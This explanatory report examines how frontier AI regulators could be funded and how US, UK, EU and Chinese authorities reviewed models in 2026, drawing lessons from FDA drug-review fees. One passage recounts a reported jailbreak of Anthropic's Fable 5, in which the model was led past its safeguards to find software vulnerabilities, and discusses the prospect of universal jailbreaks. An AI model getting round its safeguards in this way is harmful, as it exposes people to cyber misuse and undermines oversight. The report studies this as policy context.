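# Fee-funded licensing and regulatory capacity for frontier AI oversight

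## How regulators are paid, and what a licence does

A fee-funded regulator is a public body that draws some or all of its budget from the firms it oversees. Governments fund drug review, reactor safety and bank supervision partly or wholly this way. Some are now considering the same for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws often define these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10^26. Governments must decide what a developer has to obtain from the state before it trains or releases a model, and who pays for the checks.

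The United States has not settled how to pay AI regulators or what a licence should do. Federal policy has rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported in October 2026. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, a Common Dreams opinion piece from autumn 2026, wanted to go further and called for a full public licensing system, which it noted did not exist.

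### Registration, licence and review

Registration requires a firm to file information, and sometimes to pay, before operating. The regulator records the filing without judging whether the activity is safe. A licence is permission that a firm must have before it does something, and the regulator can refuse or revoke it. In a pre-release review, a government or outside body examines a model before the public can use it. The review can inform a licensing decision, but it can also be voluntary and lead only to advice.

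A government could impose any of these requirements at several points in a model's life. It could require a developer to register a training run that will cross the compute threshold, hold a licence before the run starts, or submit the finished model for review before release. A model also goes through a period of internal use between training and release, when the developer's own staff work with it.

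*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares requiring a licence to release a model with requiring one to develop it. The white paper had contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It notes that a licence at release is closer to existing practice, since a drug company can sell a drug only after proper testing. But for AI, a licence at release may come too late. Thieves can steal a model before its release. Developers also try models out on paid testers and use them in-house, which blurs the line between development and deployment. Some developers may never release a model, and instead use it to produce intellectual property that they sell in another form. A licence to develop could therefore require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each training run. Requiring permission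 this early has some precedent. In the United States, an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may test it.

A licence also differs from a power to block, because a model that needs a licence can't be released until the regulator acts. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, circulated a draft federal bill that relies on outside evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. As Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains, the department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. A release would go ahead unless the department acted in time, so a staff shortage would lead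 to missed risks rather than the delays it causes under a licence.

### The argument over licensing AI, 2023–2024

Licensing entered the American debate through Senate testimony in 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and that could revoke the licence. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also called for a licensing regime, with security guarantees before deployment.

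Anderljung and colleagues took a narrower position that year, considering licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation look inadequate. They thought the burden of licensing could be disproportionate to the danger from 2023 models. As an alternative, they described a supervisory authority that sets standards and fines developers who break them. Such an authority acts after a breach, which is a weakness if the harm is very large.

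Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, rejected licensing in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). He called it anti-competitive because a licence primarily serves to exclude. The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and in Wheeler's experience their commercial holders gained economic power, turned it into political power, and weakened the public duties attached to their licences. He also called licensing impractical because anyone can download an open-source model. Unlicensed AI would spread like pirate radio, and the FCC once traced a pirate station to a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler still wanted a federal agency with enforceable standards for all AI providers, not just the largest.

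The spectrum comparison is weaker than it looks, because radio frequencies are scarce and one station's licence shuts out another, whereas a safety licence is open to any firm that meets the standard. Safety licensing excludes firms through the cost of meeting that standard, which includes the regulator's fee. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller developers. The point about open models is harder to answer. It is strongest for fraud and discrimination, the harms that most concerned Wheeler, because small models can assist them just as well as large ones. A licence aimed at preventing mass casualties can ignore small models only while they lack the dangerous capabilities.

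Neither side disputed that somebody in government would need to understand the technology. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assumed that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information. They urged governments to quickly build regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, equipment, access and money a regulator has for its task.

### Three sources of money

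An appropriation is money that a legislature grants a regulator from general taxation. A user fee is a charge for a particular service, such as reviewing an application. A levy is a recurring charge that spreads a regulator's running costs over the firms it oversees; US statutes often call it an assessment.

American documents tend to use one name for the last two. An example is *User Fees* (2023), by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies work. Its definition covers any charge for a good or service that an agency provides to the payer, and any charge on a regulated firm that supports a programme from which the firm at least partly benefits. Revenue from the two responds so differently when business slows that it is useful to distinguish them.

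The US government has long charged user fees. Fees provided all of the customs service's funding for its first 60 years, according to The Regulatory Review's *User Fees Imposed by Federal Agencies* (2024). *User Fee Programs* (Lietzan, 2023), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), puts federal collections at $571.6 billion in fiscal year 2022, more than three times the figure twenty years earlier, though much of that total comes from outside regulation.

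Many regulators are funded by both fees and taxes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains in *Designing and Implementing Federal User Fees* (2015) that when a service benefits both the payer and the public, the fee may cover only part of the cost. For example, drug companies pay part of the cost of reviewing their applications, and taxpayers pay the rest. Cost recovery is a rule that fees or levies must cover all or a stated share of a regulator's costs.

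### Choices in fee design

GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015) compares ten regulatory fees at six federal agencies. Some are due when a firm files an application, while six of the ten are due quarterly, twice a year or annually. Application fees are easy to enforce because the agency can hold back approval, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does when it withholds an engine certificate until the manufacturer has paid. Scheduled fees take more work to enforce but give the agency a steadier income.

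A regulator can charge each firm a flat fee, or base the fee on the hours its staff spend on the firm, the assets a bank holds or the value of the securities sold on an exchange. Hourly fees closely track the regulator's effort, whereas under asset-based fees a large, simple bank may pay more than a small, troublesome one.

Exemptions reduce the effect of fees on small firms. Eight of the ten fees had special terms for these firms. For example, the EPA may reduce its engine fee if the full fee would exceed 1 percent of projected retail sales of the vehicles or engines that the certificate covers.

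The legislature, the agency or both can set the fee rate. Congress wrote the fee for each pesticide application into statute. It required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover about 90 percent of its appropriation, as of 2015, and let the commission decide how to divide that amount among its licensees. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set both the total and the rates. A statutory rate protects payers from a regulator that overcharges, but correcting it takes a new law. ACUS therefore advises Congress to specify in the statute whether the agency must review its fees periodically and whether its power to charge them expires.

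A regulator may have the power to collect fees but not to spend them. GAO found that at the end of fiscal year 2014 the Securities and Exchange Commission had $6.6 billion in accumulated fees that it could not spend without a further act of Congress. The EPA's engine fees went into a fund from which Congress had appropriated nothing for the engine programme, and the balance had reached $370 million. Firms in such a scheme pay for regulation that the regulator may never be able to carry out. Some statutes guard against the related danger that the legislature will treat fees as a reason to cut its own contribution. For example, the agency may not charge pesticide fees in any year when the appropriation falls below a set minimum.

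### A regulator with a $60 million budget

The choice of trigger and measure matters most when income and workload part company. Take an invented regulator that costs $60 million a year and receives 100 applications. It could raise the money in three ways:

- a fee of $600,000 per application;
- an hourly fee of $300, if reviewers log 200,000 hours a year, or 2,000 for each application;
- a levy of 0.2 percent on the industry's revenue, if that revenue is $30 billion.

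Each brings in $60 million. GAO observed that the costs of fee-funded programmes do not necessarily fall in proportion when collections drop. If, for example, $40 million of the budget is fixed (permanent staff, laboratories, computing) and $20 million varies with the number of applications, halving applications from 100 to 50 would lower the total cost to $50 million, and doubling them to 200 would raise it to $80 million.

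| Charge | 100 applications (cost $60m) | 50 applications (cost $50m) | 200 applications (cost $80m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 per application | $60m | $30m | $120m |
| $300 an hour, 2,000 hours each | $60m | $30m | $120m, if staff can work the hours |
| 0.2% levy on $30bn of revenue | $60m | $60m | $60m |

With 50 applications, the flat fee and the hourly fee each leave a shortfall of $20 million, while the levy leaves a surplus of $10 million. The regulator would have to raise the flat fee to $1 million to close the gap. Under a strict cost-recovery rule, it would cut the levy rate to about 0.17 percent the next year. The hourly fee's shortfall shrinks to $10 million if the remaining applications are the difficult ones and the variable cost also rises with the hours. At 3,000 hours each, the applications bring in $45 million, and with a variable cost of $100 an hour, total costs are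 $55 million.

When applications double, the ranking reverses. The levy falls $20 million short. The flat fee produces a large, immediate surplus because firms pay on filing. The hourly fee raises money only for hours worked, so if the regulator cannot hire, it still bills 200,000 hours and collects $60 million, with 100 applications waiting.

Reserves can carry an agency through a bad year, and both the OCC and the patent office keep them. They help less with a sudden surge in applications, which a fee increase can help cause. US Citizenship and Immigration Services announced an average fee increase of 86 percent that took effect in July 2007. According to GAO (2009), applications that month were double those of June, partly because of the increase, and the agency fell behind on 1.47 million of them. More fee revenue was coming, but the agency could not process the applications in time.

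### The case for fees and the worry about them

Economists usually justify user fees on the grounds that a price stops people from overusing a service. Lietzan doubts that this applies where the law makes the service compulsory, since a firm that needs approval to enter a market will apply at almost any price. She also finds that the usual fairness argument, that those who benefit should pay, fails for general charges on a regulated industry. The remaining argument for fees is that they raise revenue. Application fees grow with the workload, and a regulator that may keep them need not wait for the annual budget. Congress keeps its control, but the Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* notes that a general move between fees and annual appropriations would probably shift responsibilities between the committees that write agencies' statutes and those that write their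 budgets.

The worry with fee funding is regulatory capture, in which a regulator drifts towards serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. The worry is greater when the regulator depends on a few payers. In the invented industry, a company that earned half the revenue would supply $30 million of the regulator's $60 million under the levy. Banks already have similar leverage over the OCC, because they can switch from a federal charter to a state one and stop paying it. OCC officials told GAO that, for this reason, their reserve helped them stay independent.

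Rules can weaken the link between payment and decision. The US Food and Drug Administration negotiates with drug companies over when it will finish a review, but not over the outcome. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment does not depend on the results. That condition removes the most direct incentive to favour the developer, but if developers can choose among evaluators, an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

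Tax funding does not guarantee protection against capture either. Anderljung and colleagues attribute capture partly to a lack of expertise, which leaves officials reliant on what the industry tells them, and a regulator with a small appropriation may be unable to hire experts. Assessing fee funding therefore requires checking, in the record of older regulators, whether fee income kept up with the work, whether it produced trained reviewers soon enough to shorten the wait, and whether legislatures left the money alone. It also requires checking whether firms that paid for their own oversight got quicker decisions or more favourable ones.

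## How frontier models were reviewed before release in 2026

The US government reviewed frontier models in 2026 without a licensing law or fees for developers. Officials tested models under voluntary agreements, and in June an executive order set out a way for developers to share models early. The government went further twice that month, using export controls against two Anthropic models and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

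### Testing by agreement

The AI Safety Institute, a small federal body, announced the first two of these agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. The institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the start of Trump's second term, it seemed likely to shift from safety to speeding up AI development, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), but it kept testing models.

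CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its two earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often provide a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what it can do without them. Staff from other agencies may participate, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

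These agreements give the government access to a model but no authority over its release. CAISI's findings can lead a developer to make what NIST calls voluntary improvements, but CAISI cannot require them.

### The executive order of June 2

By early May the White House was considering stronger measures, including clearance of new models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reported that a draft order that month would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that President Trump called off a planned signing because he did not want to slow innovation. The version he signed on June 2 allowed 30 days.

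The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a voluntary process. It has these steps:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and the NSA's director sets the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
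2. A developer asks whether a model it is still working on meets that definition.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive the model.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order expressly avoids authorising any mandatory licence or preclearance. It names no fee and makes the work subject to the availability of appropriations.

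The 30 days limit only how long the government has access to the model. Officials don't have to reach a conclusion in that time, and there is no consequence if they don't. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they may have it before the public does, so the total wait can exceed 30 days. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the process unless it also scored highly on hacking.

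### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday, June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, presumably because it had no reliable way to check citizenship.

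Export controls normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, but they also cover a "deemed export", in which a foreign national receives the technology inside the country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic now needed a licence to serve foreign users. This was legally consistent with the executive order, because the order's disclaimer of licensing applies only to its own section on frontier models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers.

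The government cited national security. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public. Other models on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

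Anthropic compared the jailbreak with what anyone could already do using other products. By Anthropic's account, the government had acted because a safeguard had failed. A jailbreak that yields nothing new is harmless by the company's measure, but it may still be a sign that the same safeguard will fail on a more dangerous request. Anthropic expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, because no developer can completely prevent such jailbreaks.

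Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic it no longer needed a licence. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. The reversal does not show who was right about the risk, since officials may have dropped their concern or Anthropic may have addressed it.

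For weeks before Fable 5 launched, US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attacked its safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. The testing ended without a formal decision, so when Commerce intervened, Anthropic had no approval to cite and Commerce had no earlier finding to overturn. Anthropic wanted a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe models, based on technical facts, and did not object to government power itself.

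### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Sol was the most capable of the three. OpenAI said in its launch post that the government had asked it to limit access at first to a small group of partners, and that it had told officials who they were. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, there were around 20 partners, and the government had approved them all. OpenAI released the models to the public on July 9, 13 days after announcing them.

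The restriction's only legal basis was OpenAI's consent. The framework that the executive order called for did not exist yet and was not due for another five weeks. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but that would have been risky after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. The concern was again cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported that Sol's largest gains were in finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. OpenAI accepted the restriction as the best route to a wide release within weeks, but did not want it to become the "long-term default". It asked for a process that would work the same way for each future model.

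OpenAI also changed the product. Altman spoke of "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The remark doesn't identify the changes or which of them officials had asked for. OpenAI had strengthened its protections against sensitive cyber requests and repeated misuse before the preview began, so outsiders can't tell whether the 13 days made the model safer or mainly delayed its release.

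| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2026 | June 12 to June 30 | June 26 to July 9 |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |
| Stage | After release | Before public release |
| Legal basis | Export controls | Request that the company accepted |
| Concern | A reported jailbreak | Gains in cyber capability |
| Access meanwhile | No customers | Around 20 organisations |
| Company's objection | No written evidence, no fair process | Unsuitable as a permanent arrangement |

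### A framework known only to some developers

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and announced this two days later. It did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using the framework, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the leading developers had not seen the details of the final version before a briefing in early August.

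Smaller companies and developers of open models were mostly absent from the discussions. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, relayed their argument that secrecy entrenches the largest developers. A company that knows the threshold can allow time for a review in its launch plans, while one that doesn't may not learn of the requirement until its model is finished.

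Officials have a good reason to keep parts of the review process secret. If they published the questions in a cyber benchmark, they would reveal which attacks worry them most, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on the test. But without disclosing any questions, the government could still publish who decides, how long a review takes, what a developer must submit and how to contest a finding.

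The results, like the rules, are private. Neither the administration nor the developer has to publish them, or even disclose that a review took place. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, because Altman mentioned it. He called the process "productive".

### Criteria, staff and disagreement

Missing criteria contributed to both delays in June. Anthropic had no published rule to show how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act, and OpenAI submitted GPT-5.6 before anyone had defined a covered frontier model. Publishing the framework would have solved only part of the problem, because the science of testing is also unsettled, especially for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told AP that older methods check only whether an agent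 completed its task, such as booking the right flight, and miss serious mistakes along the way.

Disagreement over risk explains much of the Fable 5 episode, in which Anthropic disputed the danger. It explains little of the GPT-5.6 episode, because OpenAI objected to the procedure and carried out the changes. A published test would have narrowed the dispute with Anthropic but might not have ended it, since the two sides could still have argued about what the jailbreak showed.

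Neither delay can be traced to a shortage of reviewers. In the Fable 5 case, the government intervened after testing had taken place, and Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" after the GPT-5.6 talks. But CAISI's leadership was unstable. Its first director of 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, left after four days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). CAISI then had no permanent director while the administration completed its framework.

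### Budgets and powers

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November 2026. This is a sixth of the cost of the hypothetical regulator in the previous section. The figure excludes the people and classified facilities that the NSA and other agencies contribute to reviews, but CAISI is the office that the Commerce Department made the industry's main contact for testing.

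AP puts the budget of the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, at roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's. Like CAISI, the institute relies on agreements with developers. It has no statutory power to demand a model or block a release, so its larger budget pays for deeper testing of whatever developers choose to share.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the other two lack. The AI Act requires developers to notify the Commission when a model reaches a compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure common in American laws. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers still do not need the Office's approval before releasing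 a model, so a slow review does not by itself delay a launch.

In the United States, technical expertise and the power to compel companies belong to different agencies, even within the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models but cannot restrict them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the order against Anthropic, runs export controls, which are designed to control who may receive a technology. The bureau could use them to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5, but they were badly suited to requiring a specific fix and checking it.

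A fee could easily cover CAISI's present budget of $10 million. The five developers with testing agreements would each pay $2 million if they split it equally. Matching the UK institute's budget would cost each about $16 million. OpenAI, a likely payer, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

Money would not solve the institute's other difficulties. CAISI stopped publishing its safety assessments, and by August members of Congress were asking why. In the autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". AP reported, citing two former officials, that the White House had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, while others think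 that closer ties to the president might bring the institute more money. An annual appropriation gives the institute little protection from political pressure. Fee income might protect it better if it could spend the money without White House approval.

### Filing and assessment in China

China requires much more of developers before a public launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider tests its own model or hires someone else to test it, then submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials examine the file and pass it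 to the national administration, which makes the final decision. Officials can refuse a filing, so the procedure works much like licensing.

The general outline of the test is public. A technical standard from early 2024 lists 31 kinds of risk, from incitement against the state to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The provider must write at least 2,000 questions and test the model on a random sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions sampled from a separate set that it ought to refuse. Providers can therefore practice for the test before they apply, which American developers could not do in June 2026.

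The rules for filing an algorithm give officials 30 working days once the documents are complete. A request for more material can postpone the start of that period, so an applicant may wait much longer in total. The measures set no application fee. Taxpayers fund the officials' work, and providers pay to prepare the assessment.

The administration reported that 302 services had completed the process by the end of 2024, so the system can handle many applicants. But much of the process checks political content, which officials can judge by reading a model's answers to a list of test questions. Such a list is less useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because testing whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, takes specialists, computing power and repeated attempts. China's numbers are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a government could examine a model such as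 Mythos 5.

### What a deadline would add

The White House then turned towards self-policing. On September 29, six AI companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes. Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, said that mandatory incident reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Such reporting informs the government after something has gone wrong, so it does not replace a review before release.

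Some members of Congress want to make that review compulsory. On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* summarises. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release and after any substantial modification. The NSA would check whether a model had serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

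A 60-day limit on reviews would remove the uncertainty that Anthropic and OpenAI faced in June, since developers would know the longest possible wait. But whether a model was fully reviewed before release would then depend on the reviewer's budget. If the NSA had enough specialists to examine two models at once, and each examination took the full 60 days, it could complete about 12 a year. If developers submitted 20 new or substantially modified models, about eight would reach the public without a completed review, even though launch statistics would show them released on time. To prevent this, Congress would have to let the NSA's reviewing staff grow with the number of submissions, and a fee on each submission could help pay for that.

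## Drug review at the US Food and Drug Administration: fees in exchange for deadlines

Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies fees for its reviews under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The fees let the agency hire more staff, and in return it commits to finishing most reviews by a set date. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so a slow review costs the company sales and keeps patients waiting. Several proposals for licensing frontier AI take the FDA as their model.

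### The backlog and the bargain

Before the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025) is the transcript of a meeting that opened the latest round of renewal. Andrew Kish, who directs an FDA planning office, described the overdue applications of that period at the meeting. Martin Makary, who headed the agency in 2025, passed on stories of companies that delivered applications by hand and saw boxes they had dropped off up to a year earlier still at the back of the warehouse. Trade groups said that a review used to take more than two years and that more than 70 percent of medicines were first approved outside the United States. AIDS activists also pressed for faster reviews in the 1980s because patients had few treatments.

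*Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* (Gaffney, 2025) describes the resulting deal as a quid pro quo. Companies wanted faster reviews, the FDA needed more staff to provide them, and Congress had not appropriated enough money to hire that staff. Delay is so expensive for drug companies that the fee hardly deters them. A drug with sales of $365 million a year brings in $1 million a day, so today's full application fee is less than five days of its sales.

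The fee does not buy approval. The FDA hires its own staff, and it hires them to work on general topics rather than on a particular company's application. An employee's salary may come partly from fees and partly from taxes.

### What companies pay

In fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, an application costs $4,600,753 if it requires clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. Companies also pay an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each approved prescription product, for up to five products under one application. The application fee is a user fee, while the programme fee works as a levy. Both rates fell slightly from the year before, although RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* puts the programme's base revenue almost 6 percent higher, at about $1.5 billion. Rates can fall while the total rises because the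 FDA sets them by dividing the revenue it needs among the payers it expects.

Since the 2017 renewal, application fees have supplied 20 percent of the target revenue and annual programme fees 80 percent. The 2025 target of about $1.5 billion therefore comprised roughly $300 million from the equivalent of 70 full application fees and $1.2 billion from about 3,000 programme fees. If the number of paying applications halved, the FDA would lose about 10 percent of its fee income that year. The hypothetical regulator in the first section would lose half if it relied wholly on application fees.

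Relying heavily on the levy also suits the FDA's work, much of which happens before a company applies. The agency received 128 applications in fiscal year 2024, but it was also tracking nearly 12,000 active files on drugs in development and receiving more than 4,500 meeting requests a year. Most drugs that enter human trials never win approval, so a fee due only at filing would raise nothing from them. Currently, companies with drugs on the market pay much of the cost of advising companies that have none.

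Many applications are exempt from the fee. A small business can get a waiver for its first application, and applications for rare-disease drugs are usually exempt. In four of the five years before the 2025 meeting, companies paid the fee on fewer than half of applications. Kish estimated that the application fee would be about half as high without waivers, though he was not recommending ending them.

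Fees covered 7 percent of the cost of drug review when the programme began and cover 78 percent now, according to the FDA. They make up a smaller share of funding for the agency as a whole, which also oversees food, medical devices and tobacco. Gaffney puts the FDA's total user fees at $3.3 billion in 2025, a little under half of its $6.9 billion budget.

### How the review period works

The FDA aims to act on 90 percent of standard applications within 10 months and 90 percent of priority applications within six. Priority review is for drugs that could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the period starts when the FDA accepts the application, after a 60-day initial check. The company therefore waits about 12 months from submission for a standard decision, or eight for a priority one.

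The FDA can meet its deadline without approving the drug by sending a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies the company must correct before approval. The company may then resubmit, which starts another review. A drug can therefore take years to reach patients even if the FDA meets every deadline.

KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* notes that no law requires the FDA to meet the deadline, and that a drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, even if the deadline has passed. Under the bill that Gottheimer and Lawler introduced for AI models, by contrast, a developer could release its model if the government missed its deadline.

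The FDA comes under pressure every five years, when its power to collect fees is up for renewal. It negotiates a commitment letter with the industry, setting out what it will do and by when, and Congress then decides whether to renew the fees. Early letters dealt mainly with reviewing applications. The current one contains 42 review and meeting goals and more than 250 other commitments, from new guidance to computer systems. The FDA usually achieves its goals for applications but has trouble with those for meetings with companies, which have become much more frequent.

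### Faster reviews

Review times fell after 1992. KFF Health News reports that the average fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, a trade group, told the 2025 meeting that the average was now often below 10 months. Makary said that 34 of the 50 new drugs that the FDA's main drug centre approved in 2024 reached the American market before any other.

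These figures alone do not show that fees made reviews faster. AIDS activists would have pushed for faster reviews under any system of funding, and companies may have learned to submit better applications. In *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues (2003) found that review times depended on the number of FDA staff, whether fees or taxes paid for them. Congress could therefore have achieved much of the improvement by appropriating more tax money. The practical argument for the fee is that Congress had not done so before 1992.

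### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadline could also lead the FDA to approve drugs before it fully understands their risks. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. They found that once the act was in force, approvals bunched in the weeks before the deadline. They then checked whether drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems after going on sale than drugs approved at other times.

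Drugs approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a safety withdrawal (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8). They had 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American drug label (1.2 to 20.5), and 3.3 times the odds that the manufacturer would discontinue at least one dosage form (1.5 to 7.5). Withdrawals are rare, so the intervals are wide, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight increase in risk to a very large one.

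FDA staff led by the economist Clark Nardinelli challenged the study in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the journal printed a correction. Carpenter and his co-authors revised their data but maintained that drugs approved just before the deadline had more safety problems. Because of the correction, the odds ratios above are not a definitive estimate of the size of the effect.

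The bigger problem is that the timing of an approval isn't random. Reviewers can approve a straightforward drug early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline may be riskier to begin with. Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved soon after it helps, because both groups were slow. But the two groups could still differ in other ways. The FDA may have used the extra time to get more data on the later drugs, or may have let the deadline pass only for certain kinds of drug.

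Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011) studied a longer run of approvals in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. They again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. This time they matched similar drugs to reduce selection bias. Congress's changes to the timetable offer a further check, because if deadlines cause the pile-up, it should move when they do. The 10-month period for standard drugs, for example, dates only from 1997.

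The second study also proposed a mechanism. Records of the FDA's advisory committees, the outside experts it consults on difficult drugs, suggested that deadlines cut short the last stage of a review, when the agency decides what the label will tell doctors and how to manage known risks. A drug that deserves approval can still cause avoidable injuries if its label is inadequate. The study associated the safety problems it counted with tens of thousands of additional hospitalisations, adverse reactions and deaths.

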